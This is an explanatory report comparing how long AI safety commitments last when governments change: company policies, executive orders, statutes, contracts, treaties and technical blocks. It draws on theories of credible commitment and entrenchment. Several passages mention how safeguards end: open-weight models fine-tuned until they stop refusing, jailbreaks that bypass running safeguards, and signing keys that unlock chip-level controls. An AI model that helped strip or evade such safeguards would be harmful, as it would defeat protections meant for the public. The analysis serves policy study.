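# How Long AI Safety Commitments Last When Governments Change: Technical Measures, Contracts, Treaties and Statutes Compared

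## The forms a safety commitment can take and the ways it can end

A safety commitment is a rule, promise or design feature meant to keep an AI developer, user or government within safe limits in future. Legal commitments get their force from a statute, treaty, contract or executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies). Engineers build technical commitments into a model, chip or service, and anyone who wants to break one has to change or get around what they built. Companies also adopt their own safety policies, which they can rewrite unless a law or contract holds them to the text.

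The officials who wanted a rule may change their minds or lose an election to people who may not want it. This has happened to AI safety rules in the United States, where President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). In June 2026 Trump signed a testing order of his own.

### Weights, fine-tuning and the cloud

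An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Once weights have been published, nobody can recall the copies.

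Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Other people can use it to remove those refusals, so anyone who holds the weights can undo a safeguard that exists only in them.

In cloud deployment, the developer keeps the weights on servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the operator can add checks around the model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, maintains programs called classifier guards that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and exempts some trusted users from them. The controller of a technical commitment is whoever can change it. That may be whoever holds the weights, the servers, or the signing keys, which are secret codes a manufacturer uses to approve the software a chip will run.

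### One rule in six forms

One possible safety rule is that a powerful AI model must pass a danger test before its developer releases it. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon or can break into a computer network on its own. The table shows this same rule in each form, using American procedures where national law matters.

| Form | The rule in this form | Who makes it | Who can change it, and how | How fast |
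|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company tests its models and holds back any that fail | Management and the board | The same board, by adopting a new version | Days to weeks |
| Executive order | Agencies test models before release | The president | Any sitting president, by signing a new order; Congress, by passing a law; a court, by striking the order down | Same day, for a president |
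| Statute | Developers may not release a model that has not passed | Congress and the president | Congress, by passing a later law that the president signs, or by overriding a veto | Months to years |
| Contract term | The developer delivers only models that have passed | A buyer, such as a government agency, and the developer | Both parties, by amendment; one party, by using whatever right it has to end the contract | Days to months |
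| Treaty duty | Each state makes its developers test | Governments, usually with their legislatures' consent | All parties, by amendment; one party, by giving notice that it will leave | Years to amend; commonly three to twelve months to leave |
| Technical block | Servers or chips will not run a model that lacks a valid test certificate | Engineers at a developer, cloud operator or chip maker | The controller, by changing software or keys | Minutes on the controller's own servers; years if someone must replace chips |

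A company can rewrite its own safety policy almost as easily as it wrote it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing directors. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It has issued nine since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The February version changed the central promise. Anthropic had earlier committed to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the careless ones set the pace. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026 the company gave the trust power to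 request outside review of the company's risk reports.

An executive order stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until somebody acts against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a sitting president can normally revoke an order "without delay" and without asking the other branches, whereas only a later enactment can alter a statute. The service gives the example of a minor labour rule, an April 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union. Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Obama revoked the 2001 order in January 2009, each within a month of taking office.

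The nearest federal counterpart to the danger test is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is much weaker than the rule in the table. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no pass mark, and section 3(c) gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory licence. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, and agencies carry it out only as far as their appropriations allow. OpenAI agreed to take part the same week the order was issued, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*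 (2026). If a later president revoked the order, OpenAI would have no programme left to take part in.

Congress has not enacted the test, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compares three proposals that come close. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, the MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers without binding federal standards. Statutes are slow to take effect as well as to repeal. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

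A contract term binds only the parties, and one of them may be a government that wants to drop it. Even without renegotiating, a powerful party can make the term harder for the other to keep. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an Asterisk essay on designing AI law for hostile administrations, gives the example of the US Department of Defense, which tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

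Ending a technical block may require no formal procedure, such as a vote or notice period. The controller needs only access to the code or the keys. Anthropic recognises this problem in its recommendations for the stage at which AI can automate AI research. It says developers should then have controls that stop their own staff, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's usage rules. This is advice to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. A block in the controller's own data centre lasts as long as the controller wants it, or longer if a law prevents its removal. A block in a chip already in a customer's machine may be harder to remove, even for the chip's maker.

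A commitment's reversal cost is everything a successor needs to undo it, whether votes, time, money, lawsuits or rebuilding. Lawmakers sometimes deliberately make a commitment harder to undo, for instance by requiring a supermajority for repeal. Scholars call this practice entrenchment.

### How commitments end

Eight endings cover most cases.

- Repeal: Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 was one of 78 rescissions of Biden orders and memoranda in a single document, according to the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
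- Expiry: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has an end date, which a draft bill in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would move to the end of fiscal 2035.
- Withdrawal: the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, six months after giving notice.
- Preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject: the bill that GovTech describes would set aside state laws on AI development for three years.
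- Hollowing out, which leaves a commitment formally in place while removing its effect: Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 act that created it.
- Technical removal: someone downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.
- Bypass: a user finds a jailbreak, a form of words that draws a forbidden answer from a model whose safeguards are still running.
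- Obsolescence: in October 2024 Anthropic dropped fixed testing details, such as the share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, because research can make specific methods outdated.

Repeal and withdrawal are publicly recorded, for example by a signature or a notice, and an expiry date is known in advance. It can take years for people to agree that a commitment has been hollowed out, and a bypass may be known only to the person who uses it. Lawmakers can make hollowing out harder. Asterisk cites the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would let an employee go to federal court if the Department of Labor had issued no final decision after 180 days. An unfriendly department could not stall the case indefinitely, but it could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline.

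Whether a state AI law can be preempted depends on who attempts it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress is in a stronger position. In September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would preempt stronger state laws. A president who cannot override a state law can still use federal funding to press the state to repeal it. The Trump administration has sought to tie federal infrastructure money to how a state regulates AI, Asterisk notes.

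### Political turnover

Political turnover is a change in who holds power, or in what those in power want, after someone has made a commitment. Elections are the obvious cause, but not the only one. Britain called its November 2023 meeting of governments the AI Safety Summit. The follow-up in Paris in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists changes of government among the possible explanations for this shift, along with competing priorities and a sharper sense of rivalry over AI.

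A government can also change its position without an election. On 21 May 2026 Trump declined to sign an AI testing order, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to PBS. Twelve days later he signed a version of it. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model and the final text gave it 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both texts rule out mandatory licensing. Even so, Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the signed order as a sharp change of course. By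 the end of September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Turnover may change only part of a government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but Trump can still veto them. Turnover can also favor safety rules. Section 3(c) of the June order contains an assurance to industry that the order will not become a licensing system, and a later president could remove that section as easily as the rest.

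### Existence, effect and quality

Whether a commitment formally exists, whether it still has its effect, and whether it was any good are separate questions. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, but the office has not advised Congress since 1995. Similarly, the developer's official copy of an open-weight model can keep its refusals while thousands of people run altered copies without them.

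A commitment can also put more pressure on developers than its legal form suggests. The American testing scheme is formally voluntary, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it that way when the White House completed the framework in August. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they are right, someone who read only the order would underestimate the pressure on developers. That pressure depends on the present administration, however, and a successor could stop applying it without revoking anything.

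The quality of a safety test is separate from how long it lasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The government has published no definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria. Those changes might well produce a better test, but the next president could revoke it on the first day if it still rested on an executive order.

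## Theories of why a government's promises last or fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it will be unable or unwilling to break it later. Governments have trouble making such promises because a body that can pass a law can usually change it. Even a well-meaning government that expected to stay in office forever would face this difficulty. Elections add to it because they can bring in a new government that did not make the promise.

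### Time inconsistency

Suppose a regulator wants private laboratories to test powerful AI models, so it promises that for ten years developers will have to use a licensed laboratory and pay a fixed fee. A firm considers spending $100 million on a laboratory that would have no other use. At the promised fee, the laboratory would earn $150 million after running costs over the ten years, leaving the firm a profit of $50 million.

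Once the laboratory is built, the regulator can please developers by cutting the fee. The firm would then collect only $25 million above its running costs and lose $75 million overall. It would still keep the laboratory open, because closing it would lose the whole $100 million. Suppose the government values the testing at $60 million and the developers' goodwill at another $20 million.

| What happens | Firm's gain ($ million) | Government's gain ($ million) |
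|---|---|---|
| The firm does not build | 0 | 0 |
| The firm builds and the regulator keeps the fee | +50 | +60 |
| The firm builds and the regulator cuts the fee | −75 | +80 |

The government would gain an extra $20 million by cutting the fee later, so the firm expects a cut and does not build. The government loses $60 million worth of testing because it cannot guarantee that it will not cut the fee. A law or contract that made breaking the promise cost the government more than $20 million would leave both sides better off.

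Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the best plan stops being the best choice once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave it a general form, and the work helped win them the Nobel Prize (2004) in economics. They call a policy consistent if in every period it is the best choice, given what people have already done and given that the government will choose later policies in the same way. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of firms and households, and S the welfare of society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions respond to policy. In the second period the government takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

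∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The extra term measures how the later policy changes the earlier decision and what that change is worth. In the laboratory example, it is the effect of the future fee on whether the firm builds. The two rules give the same answer only if the term is zero.

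Kydland and Prescott's own example is a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would not build houses. But they know the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build, and army engineers then build the levees. A law against building houses there would prevent this. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment because they expected price controls.

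Even a well-meaning government can face this problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. Political turnover makes it worse, because the firm must also guess what a successor will want. If the firm puts the chance of a fee cut before opening day at q, it expects to collect 150(1 − q) + 25q million dollars, which covers the $100 million only if q is below 0.4. A promise can therefore lose much of its value before an election, while it is still fully in force.

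Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate the rules for monetary and fiscal policy and that each new rule take effect only after two years. Such a delay would protect a laboratory that had recovered most of its costs but would do little for one that had just opened.

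### Regulatory commitment

England after the Revolution of 1688 is a well-known example of a government binding itself. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, described how the Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. After the Revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise money, and it later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and lenders probably would not have lent so much if they had expected another default. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt*, doubted that the constitution alone explained this. In his account, lenders' confidence depended on the Whigs, the party closest to them, and became secure only after the Whigs were firmly in power. If so, lenders still considered which party governed as well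 as the constitutional rules.

Modern work on the subject mostly concerns utilities. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain why governments are tempted to break their promises to water and telephone companies. Most of such a company's money is in pipes or cables it cannot use elsewhere, there is room for only a few suppliers, and nearly every voter is a customer. A government can hold prices just above running costs, and the company will keep operating but never recover its investment. The temptation is greatest where courts and procedures are weak, where the government needs little further investment, and where an election is close. Companies that foresee this invest only where they can earn their money back quickly, skimp on maintenance, or choose equipment they could move or sell. The owner of an AI testing laboratory might similarly rent ordinary servers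 when the work called for specially secured ones.

Azurix, a water company, paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run a concession in the Province of Buenos Aires. The company said the province then refused promised price adjustments and imposed a subsidy without compensation. Azurix gave the concession back after about two years, although the province had not seized any of its physical assets.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They set out three conditions for a regulatory promise to hold:

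- The rules limit the regulator's own discretion.
- Something limits the government's power to change the regulatory system.
- Institutions, usually courts, enforce both limits.

Many different pricing rules worked reasonably well in the five countries, as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Where those restraints were weak, a government could need inflexible rules to commit itself. A country with strong institutions can trust a regulator with more discretion, according to *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank version of the comparison.

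Jamaica was the model case for the inflexible method. In 1988 the government gave the telephone company, later controlled by Cable & Wireless, 25-year licences with an option to renew for 25 more. The licences guaranteed an after-tax return on equity of 17.5 to 20 per cent. Because a licence is a contract, a minister could not simply rewrite it. Spiller (1992), in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, warned that so high a return for so long might give a future government a reason to reopen the deal.

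That is roughly what happened, according to Stirton and Lodge's *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (2002). The first change of government did not harm the company. Michael Manley's party won the 1989 election, and in 1990 Manley promised the company even stronger rights because he wanted a good price for the state's remaining shares. The same party won the 1997 election, but a new ministry then took over telecommunications, under a minister who favoured competition. In 1998 the minister licensed satellite operators that could carry calls around the company's network. When the company sued, the attorney general argued that the 1988 licences had been unconstitutional. Meanwhile, customers were making calls over the internet, which the company could not stop.

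The licences had by then helped to pay for a larger domestic network, so the promise had partly achieved its purpose. But it came under serious attack after about ten of its 25 years, and a change of minister mattered more than a change of party. Commitments had more protection in Britain. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, found that the courts' habit of upholding contracts kept commitments in force through changes of officials, but only as long as changes in government were not long-term.

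### Political uncertainty

Investors worry that a government will take their money. Politicians also worry that a rival coalition will replace them and undo what they did, which political scientists call political uncertainty. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) treats political uncertainty and the wish for credibility as separate motives for handing decisions to an independent agency. A government that wants credibility is trying to limit its own later choices, while one that fears being replaced mainly wants to limit its successor's.

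Measures that bind a future government also have drawbacks for the current one. Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, argued that groups in power protect their agencies with detailed mandates, deadlines and fixed procedures, even though these also hinder the agency's supporters. Opponents with enough votes to demand a compromise ask for further restrictions, and they have no interest in seeing the agency succeed. The resulting agency is often hard to capture but ineffective.

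Whether a group should accept the loss of effectiveness that comes with insulating an agency depends on how often it expects to hold power. Suppose a flexible safety agency produces benefits of 100 a year under a friendly government and nothing under a hostile one, while an insulated agency produces 60 under either. A group that expects to hold power 80 per cent of the time should keep the agency flexible, because it will get an average of 80 a year. If the group expects to hold power only 30 per cent of the time, the average falls to 30 and it should insulate the agency. The break-even point is 60 per cent.

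De Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, reached a similar result with a model of repeated elections. Groups that rarely win are the most likely to insulate policy when they do win. Strong groups can afford to wait for their next turn, and they have reason to avoid starting a contest in which each side cripples its own agencies to thwart the other. Under this model, supporters of AI safety rules will ask for rigid rules if they think their influence is temporary, but should prefer a regulator that can revise the rules as it learns if they think the public is moving their way.

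Legal protection from ministers may also fail to make an agency independent. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Some agencies with weak legal protection act freely, while others with strong protection do what ministers want.

### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a change requires. Repealing a federal statute normally involves three: the House, the Senate and the president. Revoking an executive order involves only the president. Suppose that after an election each of the three has a 0.5 probability of being hostile to a safety rule, independently of the others, and that those who are hostile always act to remove it. A statute is repealed only if all three are hostile, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.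 An executive order is revoked with probability 0.5, which makes its removal four times as likely as the statute's.

The assumption of independence overstates the statute's durability, because voters who choose a party's candidate for president tend to choose its candidates for Congress, and members of a disciplined party vote together. Suppose that with probability c a single national swing makes all three bodies hostile or all three friendly, with equal chances, and that otherwise they vary independently as before. The statute then falls with probability 0.5c + 0.125(1 − c).

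| Chance that one swing decides all three bodies (c) | Chance the statute falls after one election | Chance it survives three elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The order's figures are 0.5 and 0.125 whatever the value of c. With perfect discipline the statute has no advantage left.

The last column treats each election as independent of the one before, which overstates the danger. Senators serve six years, so only about a third of seats are up for election at a time. The filibuster also lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills, which makes repeal harder. A new majority may also prefer to spend its limited time on something else.

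The same hurdles also make a safety statute hard to pass in the first place. With the probabilities in the example, all three bodies would support one only one time in eight. Supporters who cannot wait for that will settle for an executive order, which is how most of the American rules in force on frontier testing came about.

The calculation also covers only formal repeal. A hostile president who cannot repeal a testing statute can often keep it from having much effect, for instance by appointing a director who dislikes it. If the president alone decides whether the statute has any effect, the chance of losing that effect is also close to 0.5. The extra veto players help in practice only if some of them can force the president to act, for instance through a court order or control of money the president needs.

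### Why written limits bind anyone

Counting veto players assumes that a hostile president will obey the rule that gives other bodies a veto. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) asks why powerful people ever obey such rules. For example, a popular president and most of the country may believe that a war is vital but that the constitution forbids part of it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", so a sovereign could not be bound by its own laws.

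Lawyers usually answer that courts enforce the limits. Levinson replies that this doesn't explain why presidents obey judges, who have no army. James Madison, the main designer of the American constitution, had little faith in written prohibitions, which he called "parchment barriers". He hoped to give power to people whose own interests would lead them to defend the constitution. Levinson argues that this plan works only if those people have the right incentives and the arrangements that give them power are themselves stable. Madison did not explain why opponents who could ignore a written right would accept an inconvenient Senate.

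Levinson argues that political structures can become more firmly established than particular policies. A group that loses under a voting procedure this year may win under it next year, so it has some reason to keep the procedure but no such reason to keep a policy it dislikes. By this reasoning, a law that creates a testing body and specifies who appoints its members could outlast a law that fixes a pass mark, though people opposed to the body's purpose might still gain control of it.

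### Formal and functional entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of entrenchment. Formal entrenchment sets a harder procedure for change, such as a supermajority vote. Functional entrenchment changes the interests, institutions or facts that a successor will face, without altering the procedure. The paper describes three ways to do this: strengthening allies or weakening opponents, changing who belongs to the political community, and moving decisions to a body that listens to one's allies.

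A coalition that wants lasting climate rules and expects to lose power could try to amend the constitution, pass a statute that declares itself unrepealable, or rig the election rules in its own favour. It could also create tradeable emission permits, whose owners would lose money if the scheme ended, or give wide powers to a sympathetic agency. The coalition could use any of these to make its rules last, but courts regard an unrepealable statute as suspect and a permit market as ordinary policy.

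Social Security, the American public pension programme, shows how strong the functional kind can be. An ordinary majority could repeal it at any time, but President Franklin Roosevelt meant it to create its own defenders and predicted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. A government can also weaken its opponents, as Wisconsin's Republicans did in 2011 when they cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats. The law exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

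Social Security is an example of what political scientists call policy feedback, in which a policy changes the politics that later decide its fate. Eric Patashnik of Brown University, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that policies last longer when they build coalitions with something to lose, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide their opponents. Starr's book *Entrenchment* (2019) extends the idea to institutions and technologies that have become hard to change, whether or not anybody planned it.

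Feedback can preserve some parts of a law and leave others exposed. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, survived ten years of Republican attacks. Its protection for people with existing illnesses was popular and stayed, but Congress repealed the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to control Medicare costs, both of which economists had thought important for holding down spending. The law's timing did not help either, because some costs were visible at once while major benefits took three or four years to arrive.

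Patashnik expects trouble for policies that spread their benefits thinly and impose concentrated losses, and AI safety rules that prevent disasters do both. Developers can count what testing costs them, but nobody can point to an attack that the rules prevented. The 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act would also give its opponents time to fight it while almost nobody had invested in complying.

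Auditors may be the group most likely to defend these commitments. If developers meet the White House task force's deadline for hiring external auditors, there will be firms whose income depends on audits. Those firms would have reason to lobby against repealing the audit requirement, but less reason to lobby for strict audits, because developers choose and pay them. This kind of feedback could therefore preserve the requirement while its standards fell.

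Eskridge and Ferejohn argue in *A Republic of Statutes* that some American laws have become almost constitutional because long public deliberation won over their opponents. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) disputes this, arguing that the major environmental statutes survived because they were moderate compromises and agencies adapted them skilfully, while the partisan quarrel over them never stopped. The National Environmental Policy Act made agencies study the environmental effects of their projects but did not require any particular level of protection. A similar AI law would require developers to test a model but leave them free to release it if it failed. Such a law might last for decades, but it would be a much weaker commitment than the danger test its supporters wanted.

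### Whether a legislature may bind its successors

The traditional rule is that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", as the Supreme Court repeated in *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 case about government contracts. The usual defence is that democracy gives today's majority the right to govern itself, and that it loses part of that right if an earlier majority can pass laws it cannot repeal. In 1879 the court applied the rule to let Ohio's legislature move a county seat from the town of Canfield, where an earlier statute had "permanently established" it.

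Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should abandon the rule that a legislature may not bind its successors. They first address the claim that such entrenchment is logically impossible. A statute might ban bicycles in the park and require a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later legislature could repeal the two-thirds clause by a simple majority and then repeal the ban. Posner and Vermeule's solution is to make the clause require a two-thirds majority for its own repeal as well.

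Evasion is harder to prevent. The later legislature could redefine "bicycle" to exclude anything made after 1900, order the park police to concentrate on litter, give fined cyclists a tax rebate, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Each would undermine the ban without repealing it. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts already look for similar disguised conflicts when they decide whether a federal law displaces a state law. But they take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes at all. If courts did not, the later legislature would decide for itself whether it had evaded the ban.

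Their positive case starts with credible commitment, since a government that needs a two-thirds vote to repudiate its debts can borrow more cheaply. They also point out that a majority that cannot formally bind its successors will look for other ways to do so. A Congress that wants to show resolve to foreign adversaries might entrench a large military budget. If it cannot, it might station troops abroad, knowing that a later government will find it politically difficult to withdraw them. That government might have preferred the entrenched budget to the deployment.

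Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) answered in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* that the Constitution gives each Congress full power to legislate, and that a temporary majority has no authority to take part of that power from the next Congress. In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, McGinnis and Rappaport (2003) objected that if 51 senators could pass a law that needed 67 votes to repeal, 34 senators could later preserve it against the other 66. They would accept entrenchment only if passing the law required the same supermajority as repealing it. This condition meets much of the democratic objection to entrenchment, but few AI bills would get 67 votes in the Senate.

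American courts have kept the traditional rule against formal entrenchment, so an ordinary majority could probably repeal a safety statute despite a two-thirds repeal clause. The rule does not cover functional methods, so the statute's supporters can still design a programme to make repeal politically unthinkable. Levinson and Sachs find this difference hard to justify. They consider whether formal entrenchment does more harm or is easier to identify, and neither explanation fully persuades them. Someone who objects to a two-thirds clause because it burdens future voters should also have doubts about such a programme. The stronger reason to treat the two differently is that future voters can still repeal the programme with a bare majority, if they can assemble one.

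Another objection to entrenchment is that the entrenched rule may be wrong. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, shows that entrenchment makes changes smaller as well as rarer. For example, three legislators may want to raise a tax rate from 1 per cent to 2, 10 and 20 per cent respectively. Under majority rule they may well settle on 10. Under a unanimity rule they can go no higher than 2, because the first legislator will refuse anything more. If all three later want one point more, the rate can rise to 3, but the other two will then want 11 and 21, so the gap remains even though the law has changed.

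AI rules are especially vulnerable to this because opinions about the danger and methods for measuring it both change quickly. Anthropic needed only its board's approval to drop fixed testing details from its policy. A legislature bound by a supermajority rule might have had to keep them, or settle for whatever small revision its most reluctant members would accept. It could avoid the problem by entrenching only the duty to test and letting an agency choose the tests. The agency could then keep the tests up to date, but a president who appointed its head could also weaken them without asking Congress.

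## Theories of rules built into technology

A statute needs officials to apply it, and a hostile president can appoint officials who will not. Engineers can build some rules into technology so that no official has to act. For example, if a company's chips will not load an AI model without a valid test certificate, the company cannot run an untested model on them. A law against running untested models is enforced only after a model has run, and it needs an inspector to discover the offence, a prosecutor to bring a case and a judge to punish the company.

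Scholars of the early internet introduced the idea that technical design can regulate people as law does. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that governments were not the only makers of rules for computer networks, because technical capabilities and design choices also impose rules on everyone who takes part. Courts usually act after someone has broken a rule, whereas a network can apply a technical rule automatically and in advance. Two years later, Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, which treated software as a regulator of behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. Grimmelmann (2005), who names Reidenberg as Lessig's main forerunner, argues that decisions about the internet's technical future are questions of social policy because they bind people much as laws do.

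Technical commitments may outlast legal ones because a new government can weaken a legal rule by neglecting it, while a technical rule keeps working until someone changes it. To change it, the government may need the help of engineers, who could refuse or talk to reporters.

### Ordering a change or banning the design

Lessig thought that software would remain subject to government control. The preface to *Code* describes a 1996 talk in which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined networked chips in every part of social life and warned that government would eventually claim its share of control over them. In *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage*, a review of *Code*, Hetcher (2000) discusses Lessig's distinction between East Coast code, the statutes Congress writes, and West Coast code, the software programmers write. Congress can use statutes to dictate what programmers write.

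A successor who disliked the certificate check could order the chip maker to issue software that skips it. If the maker had destroyed its signing keys, the legislature could instead ban the sale of chips with the check. An order would affect chips already in use, while a ban would take years to work because customers would have to replace their machines. Reidenberg expected governments to keep this kind of power. Kaminski (2023) reads *Lex Informatica* as saying that law was inevitable in the new medium and that technology would not let people evade it. Lessig (2006) argues more generally in *Code Version 2.0* that cyberspace has no fixed nature, only code, which people can build for freedom or for control.

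Governments find it harder to order features built into software when no company controls it. In *The Limits in Open Code*, Lessig considers how open-source software affects a government's ability to regulate the internet. Users who can read and rewrite a program can remove whatever a government has made its developers put in.

Open distribution helps a safeguard last only if users want the safeguard. An encryption program protects the person who runs it, so thousands of people have a reason to keep the protection in their own copies, and a government that wanted to remove it would have to pursue them all. A model's refusal to help make a biological weapon restrains the user, and once the weights are public, the people who most object to the refusal can remove it. Most AI safety commitments are restraints of this kind, so the success of encryption against hostile governments is weak evidence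 that these commitments would survive.

### When a technical commitment outlasts turnover

Apart from finding a bypass, such as a jailbreak, a successor can end a technical commitment by getting the controller to change it, obtaining a copy that someone else has changed, or building a replacement without it. The successor will choose the cheapest, so

reversal cost = min(cost of commanding the controller, cost of a changed copy, cost of rebuilding)

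The commitment holds while this figure exceeds what the successor would gain by ending it. Suppose a government would gain $200 million from using a model for a task its developer has blocked. Forcing the developer to remove the block would cost $300 million in lawsuits and delay, and training a new model would cost $1 billion, so the block holds. Then a thief publishes a copy of the weights without the block. The government can use that copy for almost nothing, so the commitment fails even though the other two costs have not changed.

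| Where the safeguard is | Who controls it | Can a successor command the controller? | Can others reuse one removal? | What would someone have to rebuild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into an open-weight model | Everyone who has the weights | No need to | Yes, by sharing the altered weights | Nothing |
| Filter on a developer's own servers | The developer | Usually, if the developer is in the same country | Only if the weights leak | A comparable model |
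| Lock in chips already sold | Whoever holds the signing keys | Yes, if the key holder is within reach | Yes, if the same software runs on every chip | The chips |
| Power to shut down chips held abroad | The host country | Only by pressure or force | No | A data centre at home |

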